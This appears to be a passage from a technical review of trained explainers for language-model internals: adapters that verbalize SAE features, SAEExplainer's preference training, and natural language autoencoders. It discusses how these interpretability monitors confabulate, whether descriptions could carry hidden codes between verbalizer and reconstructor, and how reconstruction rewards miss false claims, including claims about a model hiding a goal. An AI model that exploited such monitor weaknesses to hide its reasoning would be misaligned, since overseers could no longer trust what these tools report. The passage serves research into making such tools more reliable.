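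Because these descriptions are summaries of exemplars, the explainer learns to predict such summaries. It can improve on a bad description by generalizing from many others, but it has little chance to learn about a feature's effects on the model's output that the descriptions never mention.

A trained explainer can still give fluent wrong answers. The filtered training pairs all have a clear pattern and a specific label, so they include no examples where the right answer is that the feature has no clear meaning. Most features in the sample that Meng and colleagues inspected by hand had no clear meaning. The explainer will presumably write a short, confident label for each such feature, and its input contains no excerpts that would let a reader notice the mistake. Anyone who labels a whole SAE this way should score the descriptions against real activations before relying on them, which requires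 part of the corpus pass that this method otherwise avoids.

Pepper and colleagues also object that fine-tuning alters the model under study and may change the representations that researchers want to read. This is less serious for SAE features, because the directions come from the original subject model and only the explainer changes. SAEVerbalizer reduces the problem further by freezing the layers up to the injection. But fine-tuning still changes the layers that turn the vector into words, so the description is no longer the subject model's interpretation of its own vector. Pepper and colleagues instead freeze the whole model and train only a small adapter that transforms the vector before it is injected.

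## Training only a small adapter and leaving the model unchanged

Pepper and colleagues presented this method at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They train an adapter, a function $f$ that takes a feature's vector $h$ and returns the vector to inject. They use the prompt about the word "X" from Kharlapenko and colleagues and replace the embedding of X with $f(h)$. The training loss is again the cross-entropy on a known description. Gradients pass back through all the model's layers, but training changes only the adapter. Every $h$ has length 1 when it enters the adapter, so the adapter receives the feature's direction but not its strength.

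### From one parameter to 16.8 million

The team compared four main kinds of map. The parameter counts are for Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries:

- scale only, $f(h) = \alpha h$, with 1 parameter
- scale and bias, $f(h) = \alpha h + b$, with 4,097
- scale, bias and a low-rank term, $f(h) = \alpha h + UV^{\top}h + b$, with about 528,000 at rank 64
- full matrix, $f(h) = Wh + b$, with 16.8 million

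A single learned scale helps little, because the scale needed for untrained injection differs from feature to feature. The bias $b$ adds the same vector to every input. For any two features, $f(h_1) - f(h_2) = \alpha(h_1 - h_2)$, so a scale and a bias multiply all differences between features by the same factor and cannot adjust any feature individually.

In the low-rank term, $V^{\top}$ reduces $h$ to $r$ numbers and $U$ turns those numbers into a correction, so at rank 64 the adapter can respond to only 64 directions of its input. A full matrix can respond to every direction. It could map any 4,096 linearly independent vectors to any 4,096 targets, so it could memorize the answers for a small training set. With tens of thousands of features, the full matrix can't do this perfectly, but it can still memorize a lot.

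The team trained all of these on features from layer 19 of Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the loss on held-out features. The last column converts this loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to each correct token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms, as is standard.

| Map | Parameters | Validation loss | Probability per token |
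|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged vector | 0 | 4.834 | 0.8% |
| Scale only | 1 | 4.543 | 1.1% |
| Scale and bias | 4,097 | 1.787 | 17% |
| Rank-4 term and bias, no scaled copy of $h$ | 37,000 | 2.002 | 14% |
| Scale, bias and rank-4 term | 37,000 | 1.694 | 18% |
| Scale, bias and rank-64 term | 528,000 | 1.619 | 20% |
| Scale, bias and rank-256 term | 2.1 million | 1.622 | 20% |
| Full matrix | 16.8 million | 1.743 | 17% |

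Without the scaled copy of $h$, a rank-4 adapter keeps only four dimensions of the feature's direction and does worse than a plain scale and bias (fourth row).

The full matrix overfit severely. It reached a loss of 0.64 on its training features, or about 53% probability per token, compared with 17% on new features. Stopping early doesn't fix this. After one pass through the data, its validation loss was already 1.691, higher than the 1.661 of the adapter with a low-rank term, which kept improving until the third pass.

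Even so, the full-matrix adapter ended slightly ahead of the scale-and-bias adapter on held-out features from the same SAEs. Its weakness is clearer on other kinds of vectors, where the simplest adapters transfer best.

The best adapter size also depends on the number of labeled features. On a Gemma-2-9B SAE with 16,000 features, a scale and bias had the lowest loss (1.960). Adding a low-rank term of any size raised the loss, and the full matrix had the highest loss of the trained maps with a bias (2.327). On an SAE with 131,000 features for the same layer, the rank-64 version was best again.

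Validation loss is a poor guide to which adapter writes the best descriptions. Pepper and colleagues also report a hit rate, a lenient generation score that counts a text if the feature activates on it at all. On the larger Gemma SAE, the rank-64 adapter had the lowest loss but a hit rate of only 32.8%, against 38.9% for the scale and bias and 37.0% for the full matrix. On Llama-3.3-70B, a low-rank adapter did better than the scale and bias, with 69.7% against 66.8%. I would test the descriptions themselves before choosing an adapter with more parameters.

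### What the bias vector does

Adding the bias lowers the loss by 2.76, compared with 3.22 for the best adapter, which is how the team gets its figure of about 85%. This is surprising at first because the bias is the same for every feature and so contains no information about any particular one.

The bias works like an invented word in the prompt that makes the model answer in the right style. Without it, the untrained model tends to write a dictionary entry, such as "a small hill or mound of earth" for a feature that responds to event-handling code. The reference descriptions share many habits of phrasing, so the model can lower its loss on every feature by predicting that phrasing, even if it can't distinguish the features.

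The 85% is a share of the loss and probably overstates how much the bias adds to accuracy. On the larger Gemma SAE, the scale and bias cut the loss by almost two thirds, from 5.478 to 2.008, but raised the hit rate only from 28.5% to 38.9%.

Pepper and colleagues gave the adapters a vector of zeros to see what the bias contains. Since $f(0) = b$, the model then describes the bias alone. With the adapter trained on Llama Scope, the model wrote "references to specific locations and their characteristics". With an adapter trained on SAE features from the company Goodfire, whose labels often concern chat conversations, it wrote "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". With an adapter trained on Wikipedia topics, it wrote "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". Each description is a typical label from the adapter's training set and is made up, since there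 was nothing to describe.

A second experiment separated format from meaning. The team converted the Goodfire labels to capital letters, trained a scale and bias on them, and then multiplied each feature's vector by a factor $s$ before it entered the adapter. The injected vector becomes $\alpha s h + b$, so a small $s$ lets the bias dominate and a large $s$ lets the feature dominate. The results for 1,000 features were:

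| Factor $s$ | Descriptions in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

At 0.5, the format is perfect but the content is mostly wrong. The model described the event-handling feature as the assistant explaining a new concept or feature. At 1.3, it wrote "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING". At 3.4, most of the capitals are gone but the hit rate has barely dropped, so the meaning must come from the feature's vector. At 5.5, the model described the event-handling feature as being about the prepositions "on" and "at", much like the dictionary entries the untrained model writes.

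With the best factor for each feature, the adapter trained on capitals had a hit rate of 60.7%, compared with 61.8% for the normal one, a difference within the margin of error. The zero-vector outputs show that the bias supplies some default content as well as format, but the feature's vector clearly provides most of the information that distinguishes one feature from another.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a bias vector that helps a model report concepts researchers have injected into its activations. The vector seemed mainly to make the model's reports more assertive and to offset a default tendency to answer "no", without broadly changing how the model reasons.

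### Choosing among six scales

Training reduces the scale problem but doesn't remove it. In an online summary of their work, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) give approximate counts for 3,243 Llama Scope features. They tried six scales per feature and used a generous standard, counting a description as accurate if at least one of ten texts written from it activated the feature. Before training, 1,661 features had no accurate description at any scale, and 290 had one at all six. After training, 1,018 features (nearly a third) had none, and 904 had one at all six.

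The team starts with twelve factors between 0.1 and 23.3, each about 1.6 times the previous one. They try these on a few features and keep the six neighboring factors that work best for that adapter and dataset. The model then writes one description per factor, and the team keeps the one with the highest generation score. They score that description again on fresh texts and report only the second score.

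Rescoring removes the inflation that comes from reporting the best of several scores. An earlier version of the 70B results reported the best first score, which averaged 54.8% for six identical copies of the same label. After rescoring, the average was 50.0%.

The best factor also depends on the description's intended use. Small factors tend to give broad descriptions, which do well in detection scoring, while larger ones tend to give specific descriptions, which do well in generation scoring. For one feature, a factor of 0.5 gave "Syntactic formatting patterns in programming languages", with a detection score of 0.95 and a hit rate of zero. A factor of 1.3 gave "SIMD instruction patterns in assembly code" (instructions that process several numbers at once), with a detection score of 0.17 and a hit rate of 100%. The team picked this case because the two scores disagreed so strongly. Among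 the 20 most extreme cases for each of two adapters, the specific description came from the larger factor 17 times.

This selection uses some of the compute that the method saves. Each feature needs several test texts for each of its six candidates, and the subject model and its SAE must process every text. For the 70B model, generation scoring took an estimated 59 GPU-hours to compare several methods on about 1,000 features. Testing six candidates for each of the roughly 61,500 labeled features in that model's SAE would probably take several hundred GPU-hours.

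### Why the full matrix works for topic vectors

The full matrix was the best adapter on a different kind of data. Pepper and colleagues gave Llama prompts such as "Tell me about bananas" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, recorded the layer-19 activation at the end of each prompt, and subtracted the average over all topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 17 descriptions per topic. The loss on held-out topics was 1.366 for the scale and bias, 1.205 with a rank-64 term added, and 1.160 for the full matrix, with no harmful overfitting.

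The team tested the descriptions by using each one as a search query over all the topics. With the full matrix, the right topic came first for 82.9% of held-out topics, compared with 0.04% for untrained injection. Trying six scales and keeping the best result raised this to 93.7%, but picking it requires the right answer, which a real user wouldn't have, so 82.9% is the fairer figure.

This is probably because topic vectors vary in far fewer directions. More than 90% of their variance lies in about 200 dimensions, while SAE decoder directions spread over nearly all 4,096. For topic vectors, $W$ hardly matters outside those 200 dimensions, so only about $200 \times 4{,}096 \approx 820{,}000$ of its parameters have much effect, which is close to the size of the rank-64 adapter. For SAE features, all 16.8 million parameters can be used for memorizing.

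Another possible explanation was that topics had about 17 descriptions each and SAE features only one. When the team trained with a single description per topic, the full matrix still improved throughout training. With six paraphrased labels per Goodfire feature, it still overfitted, and its validation loss began to rise about a third of the way through the first pass. These results rule out the number of labels as the explanation, but they support the dimension argument only by elimination. The two datasets also differ in other ways. For example, every topic vector comes from nearly the same prompt. Training on SAE features from a narrow subspace would be a more direct test.

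### Compared with fine-tuning the model

Pepper and colleagues also trained rank-4 LoRA corrections, in the style of the activation oracles by Karvonen and colleagues, on the same data and with the same evaluation. On Goodfire features, LoRA had a hit rate of 62.3% and the adapter 59.2%, with standard errors of 0.6 points, so LoRA has a small but real advantage. On Wikipedia topics, the full-matrix adapter, rather than the one with 4,097 parameters, scored 82.9% and LoRA 81.6%, a difference that could be chance. Rank 4 is small for LoRA, and a larger correction might widen the gap on SAE features or overfit.

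Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when the task is broader than writing one short label. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trained a system to answer questions about a text from a single activation. An adapter turns the activation into several artificial tokens, and a LoRA correction adjusts the model that reads them. Using both worked best. The adapter with a frozen model did only modestly better than the model alone. The LoRA correction without the adapter learned the task's format and did well on classification, but was much weaker at retrieving facts and summarizing.

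This is not quite a fair test of frozen models, because the adapter in the frozen version was trained only to reconstruct the text, never on the questions. That adapter was also large, with about 241 million parameters in the default version. Still, a bias that suits one fixed question is unlikely to suit hundreds of different ones.

The main argument for freezing the model is that the explainer stays identical to the subject model. Freezing also makes odd descriptions easier to trace, because the adapter is the only new component. If the adapter is just a scale and a bias, feeding it a vector of zeros shows how the model responds to the bias alone. But an unchanged model can only describe what it can already put into words, and the learned bias still influences its answers.

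Freezing the model saves less computing than the parameter counts suggest, because each training step still has to run forward and backward through the whole model. Pepper and colleagues report that training one adapter took 4 to 6 hours on a single A100 GPU for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and 9 to 15 hours on three A100s (27 to 45 GPU-hours) for a 70-billion-parameter model, though they mention about 10 GPU-hours elsewhere in the paper. The largest fine-tuning runs by Meng and colleagues, on a 27-billion-parameter model, took about 8 GPU-hours. Freezing does make the training result smaller, since an adapter's 4,097 numbers fit in a file of about 16 kilobytes. Training still takes a fair amount of data. Scores for the scale and bias kept rising until there were 20,000 to 30,000 labeled features, after which more data added little.

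Pepper and colleagues also argue that a small adapter has fewer ways to learn shortcuts than fine-tuning, which adds millions of parameters. I find this persuasive for memorization, but a small adapter can still fail in the opposite way, when its bias supplies a plausible label that has little to do with the feature. The training loss rewards such labels when they resemble the reference. The scale with the lowest loss is often not the one with the highest hit rate, and Pepper and colleagues suggest training directly on description quality, measured by generation scores.

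## Training on feedback from the network instead of written descriptions

An explainer trained to reproduce written descriptions also learns their mistakes, such as Neuronpedia's "web development" label for a feature that responds to the Dart programming language. Two methods from 2026 use the subject model's activations as the training signal instead. SAEExplainer rewards a description if texts that fit it activate the feature. A natural language autoencoder rewards a description if a second model can reconstruct the original activation from it. Both methods still need written descriptions to start training, and neither reward penalizes every error.

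### Turning activations into preference pairs

He and colleagues begin SAEExplainer with a warm-up. They fine-tune an instruction-tuned copy of the subject model on Neuronpedia's default descriptions of 10,000 to 40,000 features from one SAE, which teaches it to read an injected vector and to answer in the right form. They then collect feedback on 5,000 or 10,000 features that the warm-up did not include:

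1. The explainer writes six descriptions of each feature, sampled at a high temperature so that they differ.
2. Another language model reads each description, with no other information about the feature, and writes four texts of 15 to 30 words that express it.
3. The subject model and its SAE process the texts. A description's score is the highest activation of the feature on any of its four texts.
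4. The description with the highest score becomes the winner of a training pair. The loser is the best of the descriptions that fall short of the winner by at least a set fraction of the winner's score, called the margin.

Suppose four descriptions of a feature score 12, 10, 4 and 0, and the margin is 0.5. The last three fall short of the best by 17%, 67% and 100%. Only the last two fall short by enough, and the rule takes the higher of them, so it pairs 12 with 4. The explainer learns a finer distinction from the description that scored 4, which is plausible and partly right, than from the one that scored 0, which may be obviously wrong.

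He and colleagues set the margin at 0.15, which would pair the description that scored 12 with the one that scored 10. Each score is the highest of only four activations, and the second description might well score higher if each were tested on four new texts. So some of the pairs probably have the wrong winner.

The training set excludes features if their best description scores below a threshold, or if all six descriptions score within 10% of one another. The explainer therefore gets no feedback on the features it most needs correction on, those for which every description failed.

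### The training loss

The explainer learns from the pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes winners more likely and losers less likely, relative to a fixed reference model. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

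- $x$ is the prompt with the feature's vector, $y_w$ the winning description and $y_l$ the losing one.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the explainer in training gives to a description, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made at the start of the round.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ controls how far the explainer moves from the frozen copy.

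At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training makes the winner ten times as likely as before and the loser a tenth as likely, the logarithms differ by 4.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in the first round, $\sigma$ is then 0.61 and the loss falls to 0.49. A larger $\beta$ makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the explainer closer to the frozen copy. The loss depends only on the change in the ratio of the two descriptions' probabilities, so it can fall even when the winner becomes less likely, provided the loser's probability falls by a larger factor.

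The activations don't appear in this formula because they are used only to determine which description is preferred. This is convenient because gradients can't pass from the activation back through text that another model wrote.

He and colleagues run two rounds. In the second, the improved explainer writes new candidates, mostly for the same features, and becomes the new reference model. The whole procedure takes about ten hours on one A100 GPU for a subject model with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and most of that time is spent building the pairs. It takes about twice as long for a model with 27 billion parameters.

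The warm-up and preference rounds together used about 92% of the features in each SAE for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. That leaves few unseen features for the explainer to describe, although it can also rewrite the descriptions of features it trained on. On the larger SAEs for Gemma-2-27B, the share was 46% in one layer and 23% in the other.

### What each stage added

He and colleagues tested SAEExplainer on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B after every training stage. Its scores on all three measures were lowest after the warm-up. The first preference round raised the generation score by 26% (apparently percentage points), the input score by 20.3 points and the output score by 5. The second round raised them further, to 58.4, 68.0 and 76.0 respectively. SAEExplainer then outperformed the GPT-5 and Claude descriptions on this layer.

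These figures imply that the input score after the warm-up was at most 47.7, while Neuronpedia's own descriptions scored 49.0. Imitation had brought the explainer to about the level of its training data, and training on feedback then raised its score well above that level. The output score, which measures whether a description matches the feature's effect on what the model writes, improved least, which makes sense because the reward depends entirely on what activates the feature.

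The descriptions became more specific at each stage. For one feature, the description after the warm-up was "references to naval ships and their specifications", which had a generation score of 0. After the first round, it described shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes and scored 0.8. After the second, it also mentioned the Royal Navy and cancelled ships and scored 1. For another feature, the first description covered HTML tags in general, the next was a wrong guess about table footnotes, and the last correctly described the tags for superscript.

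The ablation does not show how much the losing descriptions contribute, because He and colleagues do not compare DPO with fine-tuning on winners alone, the simpler method Choi and colleagues used to improve their explainers. He and colleagues did test how to divide a fixed budget of 15,000 features. Using 10,000 for the warm-up and reusing the other 5,000 in both preference rounds worked better than using 5,000 new ones for each of the three stages. Additional written descriptions apparently helped more than feedback on new features, even though the feedback corrects those descriptions.

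The explainer also gave similar labels to unrelated features less often. In a test on 2,000 unseen Llama features, roughly 200,000 pairs of features had very different directions. Neuronpedia's default descriptions were very similar for 15.9% of these pairs, compared with 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label covers web development and design in general, while SAEExplainer's describes HTML and CSS styling, with IDs and styles for particular page elements.

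Specific wording alone could not push the figure so far below the 10% expected by chance, so the descriptions must reflect real differences between the vectors. The average similarity between descriptions of unrelated features fell much less, from 0.475 to 0.383, so part of the large drop probably comes from removing a few stock phrases that the defaults repeat.

### What a maximum rewards

Each description is scored by the highest activation on its texts, which can favor a narrow description over a complete one. Take the neuron from earlier that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop". As with the generation score, a description that mentions only "don't stop" isn't penalized for leaving out "can't stop", and here it may even score higher than the complete description. If the neuron reaches 10 on "don't stop" and 6 on "can't stop", the narrow description always scores 10. The complete one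 scores 6 when all four of its texts use "can't stop", which lowers its average to 9.75 if each text is equally likely to use either phrase.

Taking the maximum also penalizes broad descriptions fairly lightly. If a share $p$ of the texts that fit a description activate the feature, the chance that at least one of four does is $1-(1-p)^4$. For the description "the word stop", with $p = 0.2$, that chance is 59%. Averaging over the four texts would penalize such a description far more.

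Long descriptions have another advantage, because a text writer can put everything they mention into one sentence. SAEExplainer's description of the Dart feature lists the language, a core library, a Flutter file, the "Zone" class, and the terms "async" and "Future". One test sentence included nearly all of them and produced an activation of 135.5, compared with a recorded maximum of 80.6. Something in the list therefore activates the feature, but the score doesn't show which items do, and listing items that have no effect doesn't lower it.

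An experiment by He and colleagues supports the worry about narrowness. They tried 2, 6 and 10 candidate descriptions per feature on layer 12 of Gemma-2-9B. Choosing from more candidates gives a more extreme winner, which strengthens the pressure toward high activations. As the number of candidates increased, the generation score rose and the output score fell, both steadily. He and colleagues conclude that optimizing strictly for the highest activation narrows the descriptions, and they chose 6 as a compromise.

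The generation and input scores would not reveal that a description is too narrow. The human test is better evidence because it used real texts that activate the feature, and SAEExplainer's descriptions also did best on it. But those texts activated the feature strongly, and a narrow description is likely to cover them.

A more complete reward would add a detection score on real excerpts from the whole range of the feature's activations. That would require running the network over a corpus, but only for the features in the training set.

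### Rebuilding an activation from its description

The other method doesn't use test texts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built from two copies of the subject model. One copy, the activation verbalizer, receives one residual-stream vector in place of a token's embedding and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the activation reconstructor, reads only this text and tries to produce the original vector. It is cut off after the layer that the vector came from and has a learned linear map and offset at the end.

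Both models train to reduce the squared error between the original vector $h$ and the rebuilt vector $\hat h$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 for a system that always outputs the average vector $\bar h$ and 1 for perfect reconstruction. All vectors have length 1, so only their directions matter.

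The verbalizer and reconstructor can't begin this training as plain copies of the subject model, because the verbalizer writes nonsense when it first receives a vector from a later layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 write down the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. It also teaches the verbalizer to use bold headings and short paragraphs, a style that lasts through the rest of training.

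The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning because the error can't pass back through written words as a gradient. For each activation, the verbalizer samples a group of descriptions, and the reconstructor rebuilds the vector from each one. Training makes descriptions with below-average error for the group more likely and those with above-average error less likely. If four descriptions have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the other two stay nearly unchanged. At the same time, the reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step on the same descriptions, so it gets better at rebuilding vectors from the verbalizer's current output.

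Nothing in this objective requires readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. The verbalizer's reward therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from normal prose:

$$\text{objective} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{warm}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities $\pi_\phi$ have moved from their values after the warm start, $\pi_{\text{warm}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. A phrase that the warm-started model would almost never write is worth using only if it greatly improves the reconstruction. The penalty keeps the text fluent but does not affect whether it is true.

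Anthropic's three Claude autoencoders ended with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours, while SAEExplainer took about 20 hours on one A100 for a model of the same size. Each description is also about 500 tokens long.

### A description of one moment

A natural language autoencoder describes a single activation, the state of one layer at one token of one text. A neuron or SAE feature is a lasting component of the model that is active on many tokens. The activation at a token in a Dart program contains the Dart feature along with everything else the model represents there, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that no one can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the description. Describing a feature this way would require verbalizing the activations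 on many of its exemplars and looking for what the descriptions have in common. That again takes a pass over the corpus, and it adds a second source of error.

No one seems to have published a test of these autoencoders on neuron directions or SAE decoder directions. The nearest work concerns other kinds of direction. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) verbalizes the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) adds vectors for 58 known concepts to a model's activations and checks whether the verbalizer mentions those concepts, but the verbalizer reads the whole activation rather than the added vector alone.

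These verbalizers have trained only on activations from real text, so a bare decoder direction would be an unfamiliar input. The objective could still be adapted so that an explainer describes a decoder direction and is rewarded for how well a reconstructor recovers that direction. This would not require a text writer or running the subject model on test sentences, but it would share a weakness that several researchers have found in the reconstruction reward.

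### Identifying without describing

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation requires only enough information to identify it. In their example, a description contains two claims: the state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to identify the state, the second claim can be missing or false without affecting the reconstruction score.

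Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only a little each time, and the drop did not grow during training, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text. They also had a smaller Claude model split descriptions into claims and check them against the source text. Claims about general themes held up more often than specific details. For a text about Korean court records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentions.

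They then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated false ones, though both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld interpret the damage as a sign of how close a claim is to the topic, not whether it is true, because a false claim on the right subject still helps the reconstructor. They add that every deleted claim was about the source text, so the test did not cover claims about what the model was doing.

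In July, Dingeto (2026, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*) ran a stricter test on the verbalizer that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. He replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Overall reconstruction was good, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 2.1% of the replacements made a noticeable difference (1.6% at the strictest threshold and 4.2% at the most lenient).

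When a topic was known to be present, the test detected it only 28% of the time. Dividing the result by that rate, as a crude correction, would still give less than 8%. Simple classifiers trained on the activations were also about a third as good at recovering specific facts as general topics. Most of the specifics were probably never in the activation, and the verbalizer made up plausible ones.

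*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) tested separately the two abilities that Šekrst and Geld distinguish. The reconstructor rebuilt a vector from each candidate description, and the description whose vector was closer to the real activation won. The right description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a copy of itself with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time. With 35 such comparisons, the standard error is 6.7 points, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance (50%). Paraphrasing the description without changing its meaning worsened the reconstruction by only 2.1% as much as substituting another conversation's description, so private conventions between the two models do not explain the weak result on changed claims.

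Denamganaï's test assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true. That is a poor assumption for this verbalizer, which is also built on Qwen2.5-7B. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four open models' verbalizers that Anthropic released, with another language model as judge:

| Subject model | Questions about the source text answered correctly from the description | Claims that the source text contradicts or does not support | Share of the description's tokens in such claims |
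|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

If most of the Qwen claims are false, changing one will usually replace a falsehood with another falsehood, and the original shouldn't help a reconstructor more than the replacement does. The same applies to Dingeto's changed claims. Both tests may therefore underestimate how well a reconstructor would tell true claims from false ones, but only because the descriptions contain so few true claims. The table may also somewhat understate the descriptions' accuracy, because the warm start taught the verbalizers to predict what comes next, and a judge shown only the preceding text may count a correct prediction as unsupported.

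The method is still attractive because its descriptions carry a lot of information about the source text. In the first column of the table, a reader with only the description could correctly answer questions about the source's topic, sentiment or grammar about 80% to 86% of the time, and could pick the true continuation from ten options more than 96% of the time. Bazzani and Mossing found that the descriptions can also convey things that the subject model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B for a writer's age group, the period of a book, or an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate with the verbalizer's descriptions than with the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", used the reconstructor to turn the change into a vector, and added it to the model's activations.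 The rhyme changed about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal link between the state and the output, but not that the description characterizes the state correctly.

Researchers also disagree about whether training increases false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that false claims increased as reconstruction improved. Their correlations with FVE, between 0.78 and 0.96, are for an index that gives equal weight to unsupported claims and writing defects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined, so the disagreement is smaller than the correlations suggest. Neither study found that training on reconstruction reduces false claims, although the deletion test gave some reason to expect that it would.

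Hidden codes are also possible, though no one has found them in the released models. In Dingeto's synthetic experiments, where he knew exactly what each activation contained, all five standard training runs produced false claims that the reconstructor relied on. The share of these claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23% when he switched to a separately trained reconstructor. Swapping the reconstructor therefore tests for codes more directly than paraphrasing, which might preserve the words that carry them.

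### Proposed repairs

Bazzani and Mossing, who was also an author of the original paper, took the most direct approach in November. They trained for 500 steps on Qwen3-8B, then for 50 more in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the source text and penalized false ones. Claims became substantially more accurate, and the only clear downside was that the verbalizer mentioned injected concepts less often. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, because a verbalizer can avoid false claims by saying nothing specific. The judge also checks claims only against the source text, so it can't check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested or is hiding a goal.

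They also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a learned summary of earlier positions in the text. The improved version beat the standard one on most evaluations, but not at determining whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They found that longer training can hurt. Mentions of plausible solution methods for math problems and information about a book's period increased during the first 100 steps, then declined while reconstruction kept improving.

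Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task because it can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly narrows it down to east or west. The average of those two directions is zero, so the reconstructor does no better than it would without the description, and the verbalizer gets no reward. Their system, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise using the description. The noisy copy often leaves two neighboring directions plausible, such as north and east, and the description then identifies the right one. On three models, this kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. It did not eliminate them, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may still favor unsupported wording.

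Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction, but it raised its score by merging and restructuring sentences without making more such claims. He concludes that the subject model has to change. His alternative, RECAP, trains the subject model with small extra predictors so that chosen content stays easy to read from its activations. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, a new verbalizer then named context words correctly 44% of the time, against 6% without RECAP, and the loss in the model's language ability was too small to measure reliably. A simple classifier on the activations separated the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with an AUC (the chance of ranking a random true claim above a random false one) of 0.965, against 0.823. However, RECAP works only for content chosen in advance, and it has to be part of the subject model's training, so it can't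 be used to explain an existing model.

Denamganaï suggests adding a term to the training objective that rewards a description for fitting the true account better than a closely matched false one. He has not tested it. SAEExplainer already does something similar for features, because the losing description in its training is often plausible and differs from the winner in a few details. The reward comes from the subject model's response to new text.

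Šekrst and Geld propose checking descriptions clause by clause. A researcher would edit one clause and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for that clause. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behavior changes as the clause predicts. An equivalent check is easier for a feature description. Someone could write separate test sentences for each item in a long description, such as the Dart libraries, the "Zone" class and the word "async", and remove the items whose sentences never activate the feature.

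## Testing whether a trained explainer matches frontier models, people and its own training data

Several teams report that a small trained explainer matches or beats a human expert, a frontier model, or the descriptions it learned from. Most of these claims hold up on the score the team chose. But the trained explainer often had more attempts than the baseline, or was rewarded during training for something close to that score.

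### Against a human expert

Choi and colleagues compared machine descriptions of 100 random Llama neurons with one person's. Four experts first described several neurons each, and the one whose descriptions consistently scored highest, also an author of the study, then described all 100. For each neuron, the expert read the same exemplars as the explainer, for either positive or negative activations, without seeing the machine's descriptions. The expert could score a draft with the simulator, then revise and rescore it, and wrote about three descriptions per neuron. The work took six hours, or 3.6 minutes per neuron.

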